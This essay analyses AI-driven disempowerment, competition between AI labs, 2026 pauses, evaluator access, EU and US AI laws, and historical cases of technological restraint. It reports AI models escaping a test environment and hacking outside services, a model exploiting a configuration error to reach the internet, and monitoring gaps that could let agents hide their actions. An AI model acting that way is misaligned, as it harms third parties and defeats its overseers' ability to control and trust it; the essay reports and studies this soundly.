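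Income that does not depend on citizens tempts a government to neglect them, but Drago and Laine's own examples show that this outcome is not automatic. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Norway built a strong democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies escaped the damage. Whether a government with such income neglects its citizens depends on who can remove it from power.

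*Position* (2026) concludes that governments should tax AI use before they lose interest in their citizens. It weakens its case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

Drago and Laine add to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues by describing "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring juniors and later lay off staff from the bottom upwards. They also propose a warning sign in public accounts. They would worry if taxes on AI companies provided as large a share of government revenue as oil does in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (about 75%). Corporate taxes of all kinds made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. But this share measures how little a government needs its taxpayers, and Norway shows that such a government doesn't necessarily treat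 them badly.

### Selection among AI systems

Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might hand over influence to AI, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, offers a reason why they might struggle to take it back. Natural selection occurs, even outside biology, wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones and some versions spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because firms use different systems, developers build on what they already have, and buyers copy what works. Traits that help a system spread can then become common even if nobody wants them.

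AI systems that are hard to switch off can become more common even if no firm sets out to choose them. Suppose half of the AI systems in use are easy to remove, half are deeply embedded in their owners' operations, and both kinds work equally well. If firms drop 20% of the first group and 5% of the second each year, about 85% of the systems left after ten years will be the embedded kind. Hendrycks also expects competition to favour systems with weaker limits, because an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it.

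His own example of web browsers suggests that this advantage has limits. Microsoft stopped users from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites required it. People still left for faster and safer browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022. Buyers can also choose products that are easy to leave. But hardly any of the people who left Internet Explorer gave up browsing altogether.

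### Suppliers, owners and voters

Competition between AI suppliers gives customers only limited protection. A firm that can easily change vendors does not depend on any one of them, but it still depends on the vendors as a group if it has lost the staff who could do the work without AI.

People who own assets might also keep economic power without working. Retired people already live on pensions, savings and investments, and in a much richer economy a modest shareholding could support a family. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that while everyone is born with roughly one person's labour to sell, a small group owns most capital, and ownership of AI services is even more concentrated. Property rights would therefore protect the influence of people who already own a lot. People with no assets would need a government to give them some, and they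 have more leverage over that government while it still needs their work.

In a reply to Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett questions whether losing relative power is bad. He points out that the aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution and that few people regret it. But aristocrats lost power to other people, whereas with AI it might pass to machines or to the few people who own them.

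*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic critique, argues that these scenarios still rely on AI systems being misaligned, meaning they pursue aims people do not share. An AI that served its user faithfully could presumably warn her that she was losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that every system could follow its instructions and society could still change in ways people do not want. Falk and Tsoukalas's model, in which firms automate too much, shows how this is possible. An AI that correctly advised each firm on its own profits would recommend the layoffs that leave all the firms worse off.

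The rehiring of 2025 and 2026 answers only part of the argument. It shows that managers can reverse a decision that disappoints them, at least within a year or so. They rehired because AI had saved less or worked less well than they expected. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about the case where AI does the work better and more cheaply, which would give managers no such reason to rehire.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario includes only feedback that speeds the process up. It depicts a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although people threatened by new technology have often organised against it. Such opposition could come from the many parents who would prefer a ban on AI for all students. Jedlička is right that a forecast without conflict is implausible, but the opponents may still lose. Strikes, tax revolts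 and mutinies work because governments and employers need the people who take part. If AI erodes that need, opposition has its best chance now, while the need still exists.

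## What competition has done to AI rules and pledges

People threatened by AI may have their best chance to oppose it now, but whatever they win has to survive competition. Many writers on AI governance doubt it can. They argue that whoever holds back loses ground, so companies add exceptions to their promises, governments fear driving industry abroad, and international bodies cannot compel anyone. Companies and governments made, kept and abandoned enough AI promises in 2026 to allow a first test of this argument.

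### Chesterman's argument

The law professor Simon Chesterman set out the argument in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published in Just Security while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. He starts by noting that companies, governments and UNESCO had published many principles for AI, yet developers were releasing more powerful systems ever faster and cutting or sidelining their safety teams.

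Part of his explanation is that power has moved to private companies. In 2014 academic institutions released most machine learning models. In 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

Governments could still step in, but most worry more about regulating too much than too little, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. Chesterman considers this rational for small countries, which have to follow other countries' rules anyway. But he also sees a drawback to waiting, which he explains with a dilemma David Collingridge described half a century ago. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the effort, but control has become slow and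 expensive by the time the harms are clear.

International bodies might solve the problem by binding every country at once. Chesterman proposed an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully if they promise not to build weapons with it. But he sees large obstacles. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials that are unevenly distributed, whereas AI is a vague category with countless uses. International organisations also rarely give a seat to companies, which now dominate the field. He concludes that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa.

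If Chesterman is right, we can expect companies to drop their promises once keeping them becomes expensive, governments to weaken rules that industry could escape by moving, and talks between states to produce statements without obligations. He makes exceptions for the EU and China, which he thinks are large or single-minded enough to impose tough controls. He also thinks a crisis could change everyone's incentives, as the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did before governments negotiated the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

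These exceptions make the argument hard to refute, since almost any strict rule could be attributed to an unusual government or a scare. It is more informative to ask whether those who showed restraint gave anything up, and whether the restraint lasted after the scare passed.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its policy. According to Semafor, it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that a month earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called AI such a "glittering prize" that it is very difficult to restrain.

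This is the kind of exception we would expect from Chesterman's argument. It also fits *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leading team takes fewer precautions when its lead is small. A company that is far ahead can slow down with little risk of losing its lead, so a promise to slow down matters most when the race is close. Anthropic gave up its promise in those circumstances.

OpenAI kept a similar promise. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had promised to apply safeguards during development, not only before release, if a model reached a "Critical" level of danger. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. It slowed Astra's development, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

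The company had also just had a serious accident. In July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its AI models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on the models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company described "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

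A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and in August the company reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The pause came six months after Anthropic abandoned its general promise to pause, so a company's written policy can be a poor guide to what it will do after an accident.

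Pausing put OpenAI at a real but limited disadvantage. Its two announced pauses add up to 25 days. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best American ones. Even if OpenAI had made no progress for 25 days, a developer six months behind would have closed only about a seventh of the gap, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the pauses. The risk of losing ground to Anthropic, a much closer rival, was greater, but Anthropic was holding back some of its own training at around the same time.

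OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A developer whose agents break into other companies risks lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own systems. In the models of AI races, firms that see a great enough danger to themselves take precautions whatever their rivals do. The pauses are therefore good evidence that competition does not always prevent caution, but weaker evidence that firms will hold back when the harm is to others.

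OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume training. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders may be unable to tell when a company ends a pause early because a rival is catching up.

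None of this reduced the pressure to adopt AI. An employee whose manager insisted on AI would not have noticed that any laboratory had slowed down. OpenAI kept working on its products for customers during the August pause, and the share of US firms using AI kept rising, according to Kent Applied's running table.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that AI agents acting together outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months. He proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies and coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the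 same day, according to a complaint described in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI.

In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin explains why Amodei asked for a slower pace rather than a full stop. People in the industry tend to believe that any technology that can be invented eventually will be. On that view, an indefinite pause is impractical, but a slower pace could give developers time to build safeguards.

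Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. But if assurance would be enough to make them slow down, they are in an assurance game. The quick show of agreement fits an assurance game better, but it is weak evidence, because a firm that planned to cheat would also have shown agreement.

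Senior employees of several leading laboratories had described the same predicament in a joint statement in July. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

Investors add to that pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's essay. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. Martin nonetheless expects financial markets to push strongly against a slowdown, even if the companies sincerely want one.

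Anthropic began to carry out its promise within five weeks. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block what they publish, but can ask them to remove details in a few narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model design. METR can then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must not hold shares in Anthropic or receive funding from it.

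METR was the only organisation with this level of access at the time. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

OpenAI moved later and promised less access, signing agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a later agreement with the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a retreat, but allows that the first phase could lead to something stronger. OpenAI had at least kept part of a promise that nobody could enforce, two months after the publicity that prompted it.

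Letting in evaluators is also the least demanding of Amodei's proposals. Evaluators take up staff time and may embarrass the company, but they do not slow its model training. A promise to slow down would be a much harder test of whether pledges survive competition. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Apollo evaluates AI models itself, so it has an interest in better terms for evaluators.

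### Objections from smaller firms, subscribers and governments

Smaller AI companies objected that a slowdown would protect the leaders. Bellamy told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, argued that a privately coordinated slowdown would favour the few laboratories with the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, said that rivals shut out of the market might have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

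Whether they are right depends on how a slowdown works. If everyone stops for a year, a company six months behind will still be six months behind afterwards. If only the leaders slow to half speed, it will catch up in a year. A limit on the most capable systems would therefore help smaller firms, while a freeze on all new training would hurt them. The leaders would presumably prefer the freeze, which somewhat supports Chesterman's suspicion that large companies want friendly regulation partly to raise their competitors' costs. But once smaller firms caught up, limiting only the leaders would no longer slow progress at the frontier, so the smaller firms would have to accept a limit too.

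On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this will reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They object to an agreement between competitors, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

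The subscribers are using a law meant to stop companies from exploiting their customers. If companies could agree to restrict output whenever they called competition dangerous, any cartel could claim to be protecting the public. The US Supreme Court rejected a defence of this kind in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. To win, the subscribers must still prove that the companies made an agreement. The fact that three executives publicly welcomed a fourth's essay does not necessarily mean they agreed on how fast anyone will train a model.

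The threat of such suits discourages companies from slowing down together, which would protect each one's competitive position but could make them liable for damages. A company can legally slow down alone, but it may lose ground. Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. That is plausible for inviting evaluators, which each company can do by itself, but much less plausible for a shared limit on speed.

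President Trump rejected the idea, calling AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and writing that only China was happy about such fears. His remark about China appeals to competition, but someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to slow down even if China stops. So his opposition probably comes as much from his beliefs about AI and regulation as from rivalry with China, and a Chinese promise of restraint might not change it.

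China is a harder problem for people who do take the danger seriously. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, proposed that the United States and China agree to stop training and releasing new models until both could be sure that people would stay in control of them. Amodei wrote that any such agreement must be either completely verifiable or so limited that a breach would not threaten either side's survival. That condition would rule out the agreements that would slow military rivals most, unless inspectors became far better at verifying compliance.

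Amodei also made Chinese cooperation less likely. Tom's Hardware reports that he said in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily compared his proposal to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A country that suspects the rules will keep it behind has little reason to accept them, just as Bellamy did not want a freeze that would keep his institute six months behind.

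### Laws that governments delayed and laws they kept

Laws are a better test than pledges because a company cannot repeal a law it finds inconvenient, though legislators can. The EU's AI Act covers both the use of AI and the development of general-purpose models, and legislators have treated the two differently.

| Rule | Main targets | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Suppliers and users of AI | August 2026 | December 2027 |
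| EU duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Mainly manufacturers | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| EU enforcement against general-purpose models | Model developers | August 2026 | In force |

The delays give employers and banks 16 more months, and manufacturers 12 more, to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as human oversight and record-keeping. Competition was one motive. In 2025 leaders of dozens of large European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year delay and warned that complex rules put Europe's competitiveness at risk. But legislators had also set the deadlines before standards bodies had written the technical standards companies needed in order to comply, and those standards were late. Legislators might have postponed the requirements even without foreign competition, because companies did not yet know how to meet them.

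If fear of losing industry had been the main cause, the EU should have first weakened other rules that firms could more easily escape by moving abroad. A bank that uses AI to assess borrowers in Belgium must follow EU law wherever it has its headquarters or buys its software, and it cannot take those borrowers with it if it moves. Building a model is much easier to move, yet the EU kept its August 2026 date for enforcement against model developers.

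Both decisions fit the explanation that organised opposition from domestic businesses may have weakened the rules more than fear that activity would leave. Most leading developers of general-purpose models are American, so strict rules for them put few European jobs at risk, while thousands of European firms would have to comply with the duties on high-risk uses. The businesses that opposed the rules did say they worried about foreign competitors, so the effects of lobbying and competition cannot be separated completely.

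The European Commission can now demand information from model developers, test their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, which is enough to change its decisions if it believes the Commission will use its powers. The legislators who delayed the high-risk duties also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. Competitive pressure evidently did not stop them from tightening rules where the harm was obvious and few legitimate businesses would lose out.

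American states have also passed AI laws, even though the federal government wanted fewer of them. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to register from November 2026. The largest developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has its own AI law, SB 315. New York's law covers models that people use in New York, so a developer cannot escape it by moving to Texas unless it gives up its New York customers. This reduces the risk a state takes by acting alone.

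New York softened its law before the governor signed it. Legislators had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but after technology companies lobbied, they agreed to cut these to $1 million and $3 million. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year earns $1 million in less than half an hour. The fine alone would hardly deter a company that saw a chance to overtake a rival, so the law will have to work mainly through publicity and the information it brings to light.

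Some developers want binding rules. In June 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and Altman said in September that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements. A company that wants to be careful but fears a less careful rival has good reason to ask for a rule that binds both. It might also expect smaller competitors to struggle with the cost of complying, and one cannot tell from such requests which motive matters more.

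These laws give Chesterman's argument mixed support. Legislators weakened or postponed several rules, but they still regulated developers, who can relocate most easily. Adopters got the longest delays. They also had no voluntary substitute for regulation comparable to the laboratories' pauses, because a bank that went without AI for a few weeks would do little to reassure anyone.

### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

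On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. The companies promised, among other things, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. No court can enforce the accord. Trump could sign it and still oppose regulation, because it leaves the companies to police themselves.

The accord committed more companies than Amodei and Altman could have committed alone. If Mowshowitz is right about OpenAI, though, the accord also made it easier to replace a demanding promise with a looser one, because a company that had pledged employee-level access could now point to an official agreement that called only for outside evaluation. An agreement that every company can accept may therefore lower the standard for companies that had promised more while raising it for those that had promised nothing.

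American and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

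The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would try to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims would oblige either country to develop AI more slowly. But the reporting channel would help both sides even if they keep racing, because each would want to know whether an attack on its computers came from the other government or from a runaway AI system. Neither gains much by refusing to talk, so rivals can cooperate in this way even if they would not trust each other to slow down.

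Bessent expected to advance the dialogue when the two presidents met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Afterwards he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the same summit Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said that people had to watch the technology and be careful with it.

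This was the two leaders' only agreement that year on how armed forces use AI, rather than just on how governments discuss it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. An officer who has five seconds to approve a target is involved in the decision but may not have time to find a reason to refuse. The promise is worded so loosely that each government can keep it while its army continues to cut the time officers have to think.

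## Technologies that were held back, and whether AI is like them

Most AI rules and pledges are too recent for anyone to know whether they will last, but people have tried to hold back other technologies for centuries. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) conclude from that history that nobody can prevent a technology that offers a large enough advantage. They disagree with Suleyman, who wrote that containment must be possible even though it looks impossible, and they think people should be glad that it is not. They founded Mechanize, a company that works to automate labour, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

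### The argument from Mechanize

Barnett and colleagues claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, partly because different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process the world still uses to make aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. AI seems to follow this pattern too. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

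The other reason is that societies with no contact developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army, much as the Spanish did. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies find sooner or later.

Barnett and colleagues argue that restraint works only when countries can give up a technology without losing much. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, oil, gas and dams. Nothing replaces nuclear weapons, so many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Barnett and colleagues expect efforts to prevent a technology to fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming"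 economic or military advantages. They put AI in this class because a machine could in principle do any task. They also expect full automation to beat tools that help workers, because someone has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one party's restraint rarely stops an invention. If Bell had given up on the telephone, Gray would have supplied one. But it is much weaker evidence that a rule binding both inventors would fail. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out everything people could have invented but never did. Most of these examples concern invention, whereas adoption also depends on what buyers, employers and legislators do afterwards. Barnett and colleagues concede that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use. So even if they are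 right about invention, a law on AI in hiring or a ban on AI in examination halls could still work.

Their claim that a country without AI would quickly fall far behind is a forecast. By the economists' estimates compared earlier, such a country would be 0.7% to 14% poorer after ten years. Barnett and colleagues have far more capable AI in mind, so they may expect a much larger gap, but we cannot tell from past inventions how large it would be.

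### Drago's reply

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, compares this view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He argues against it with examples of technologies that societies knew about but did not use. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas' backs. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the 14th century AD.

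A determinist could reply that carts and complex machines arrived everywhere in the end. Drago objects that no evidence could refute a claim that has unlimited time to come true. The exception for technologies without a decisive advantage has a similar flaw, because a determinist can always say that whatever people gave up was not valuable enough. Testing the claim requires estimating a technology's value separately from whether people adopted it.

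Drago's most useful example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time. Governments subsidised solar and wind power while they were still too expensive, and prices fell as production grew. This supports Barnett and colleagues' view that restraint is easier when a substitute exists, but it also shows that governments can help create one. Drago wants to do the same for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them, while ordinary workers still have money to spend on it. He co-founded a company that builds such AI, so he too has a commercial interest in his argument. In Banerjee and Wang's model, firms stop paying for human teams once AI works well enough alone, so Drago's alternative might lose its market as AI improves.

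He also suspects that Mechanize calls automation inevitable to recruit engineers, and argues that a company that believed this would not need to persuade anyone. But a company can believe automation is inevitable and still want help bringing it about sooner, which Barnett and colleagues openly say is their aim. Such beliefs do have effects. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that believing in AI's power to transform society creates pressure to get there first.

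In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett himself put the chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years at about one in three. Mechanize expects governments, investments and charity to support people if that happens. People who doubt this have a reason to prefer that nobody automates everything, even if they would automate to keep up with a competitor.

### How competition selects technologies

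Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, proposed a more limited form of determinism in 2015 and restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Critics of determinism used to say that a technology merely opens a door. Dafoe answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology, but if a rival gains an advantage from it, the group must eventually copy the rival or lose resources to it.

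His main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was gone. The restraint lasted about two centuries, partly because Japan is surrounded by sea. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded trade. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

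In this account, competition rules out some ways of living but leaves many others possible. It works slowly, and only where a rival can reach you. Dafoe says that its influence is clear over several centuries but easy to miss in the study of a single invention, where one sees people with ideas making decisions. He also thinks that military competition has declined in the modern era, though fear of an adversary still motivates governments. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, likewise argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption to avoid attack or coercion. Some historians think people have more freedom than this, even in war. Jedlička cites Alex Roland's argument that military technologies are not inevitable and that people can resist the forces behind them.

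How long a country can refuse a technology that its rivals adopt depends on how large an advantage it gives up. Suppose two countries start equally strong, and the one without AI is safe until its rival is four times as strong. If AI makes the rival grow 0.6% a year faster, roughly what executives expect, the rival will take about 230 years to reach that point. At 1.5% it will take 93 years, and at 10% less than 15. Much of the disagreement about whether anyone can refuse AI therefore comes from different estimates of how much AI is worth.

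This competition also puts more pressure on some than on others. A law firm may lose clients to a rival that uses AI, but a village school has no comparable rival to force it to adopt AI.

### Geoengineering

The research group AI Impacts has looked for technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue but held back from because of possible harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) covers one of them, geoengineering, in the form of putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Heninger estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. He puts the indirect costs, such as weaker solar power and possibly smaller harvests, at about $100 billion a year or less. He considers the risks much smaller than those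 of unchecked warming, although most climate scientists oppose the idea.

Hardly any of this value would go to whoever paid for it. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain around $10 billion a year on balance, at most 1% of the worldwide benefit. A coastal city could protect itself with dikes for the same money or less. An oil company might protect its market, but it could also lose customers in a backlash.

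Scientists and campaigners blocked geoengineering at an early stage. Before 2006 publishing about it was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a leading atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. But researchers tried to run two outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead. Public funders seldom paid for such work, partly because climate scientists advised against it, and environmental groups persuaded committees and governments to refuse permission. Large countries seem unwilling to use a technology that nobody has tested outdoors, so stopping these small experiments was enough to stop geoengineering altogether.

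That restraint is now weakening. In April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes growing interest in such methods as an emergency remedy, after several months in which warming exceeded 1.5°C. A few balloons will not cool the planet, but an entrepreneur with his own money could release them without the grants and permissions through which scientific disapproval had largely worked.

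### Nuclear power and vaccine trials

Voters, legislators and regulators held back nuclear power. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa estimates that this has sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths there each year. Italy banned nuclear power, and he estimates that American regulators made plants ten times as expensive to build. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three turning points: the cancellation of a Californian plant at Bodega Bay in 1964, an Italian referendum in 1987 and Germany's decision in 2011 to close its reactors. The last two came soon after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. France remained far more willing than Italy to build reactors.

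The restrictions also reinforced themselves. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a constant fraction. After that, countries built fewer plants and ran fewer small design experiments, so engineers learned more slowly how to make plants cheap and safe. The high cost then gave governments another reason not to build plants.

Ethics committees had a similar effect on human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, describes three major efforts to run such studies in 2020 and 2021, which carried considerable risks for volunteers and potentially immense benefits. The first trial began only after regulators had approved several conventionally tested vaccines. The Prindle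 Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that early challenge trials would have brought vaccines one to eight months sooner and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life.

Korzekwa attributes the committees' caution to how people assign blame. A committee that approves a trial in which a volunteer dies will face criticism, but hardly anyone will blame it for a vaccine that arrives late. A company that defied the committees would lose its standing in medicine and perhaps its business. The restraint worked, but if the estimate is right, it may have led to many more deaths than it prevented, so a society's ability to hold back a technology is not sufficient reason to do so.

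Korzekwa seriously questions whether anyone who could have used these three technologies would have collected much of their value. Pfizer would have sold nearly as many vaccines if it had started a month later. Everyone gets the public health benefits of nuclear power, including people who never buy its electricity. Still, replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and drug companies spend billions on trials, so there was some financial incentive to use the technologies. The cases are evidence against the claim that people develop and use whatever becomes possible, but they are much weaker evidence about what people do when one of them could keep most of the gain.

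### Weapons, cloning and encryption

Nuclear weapons are a better test, because they give their owner an advantage that no ordinary weapon can match. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. More could have built them, but Maas's count doesn't show how many, because it leaves out capable countries that never considered a programme. Barnett and colleagues are right that nobody stopped the first builders, but most of the countries that later considered the bomb did without it, some because a nuclear-armed ally promised to protect them. Enriched uranium and plutonium are also hard to make, and inspectors can look for them.

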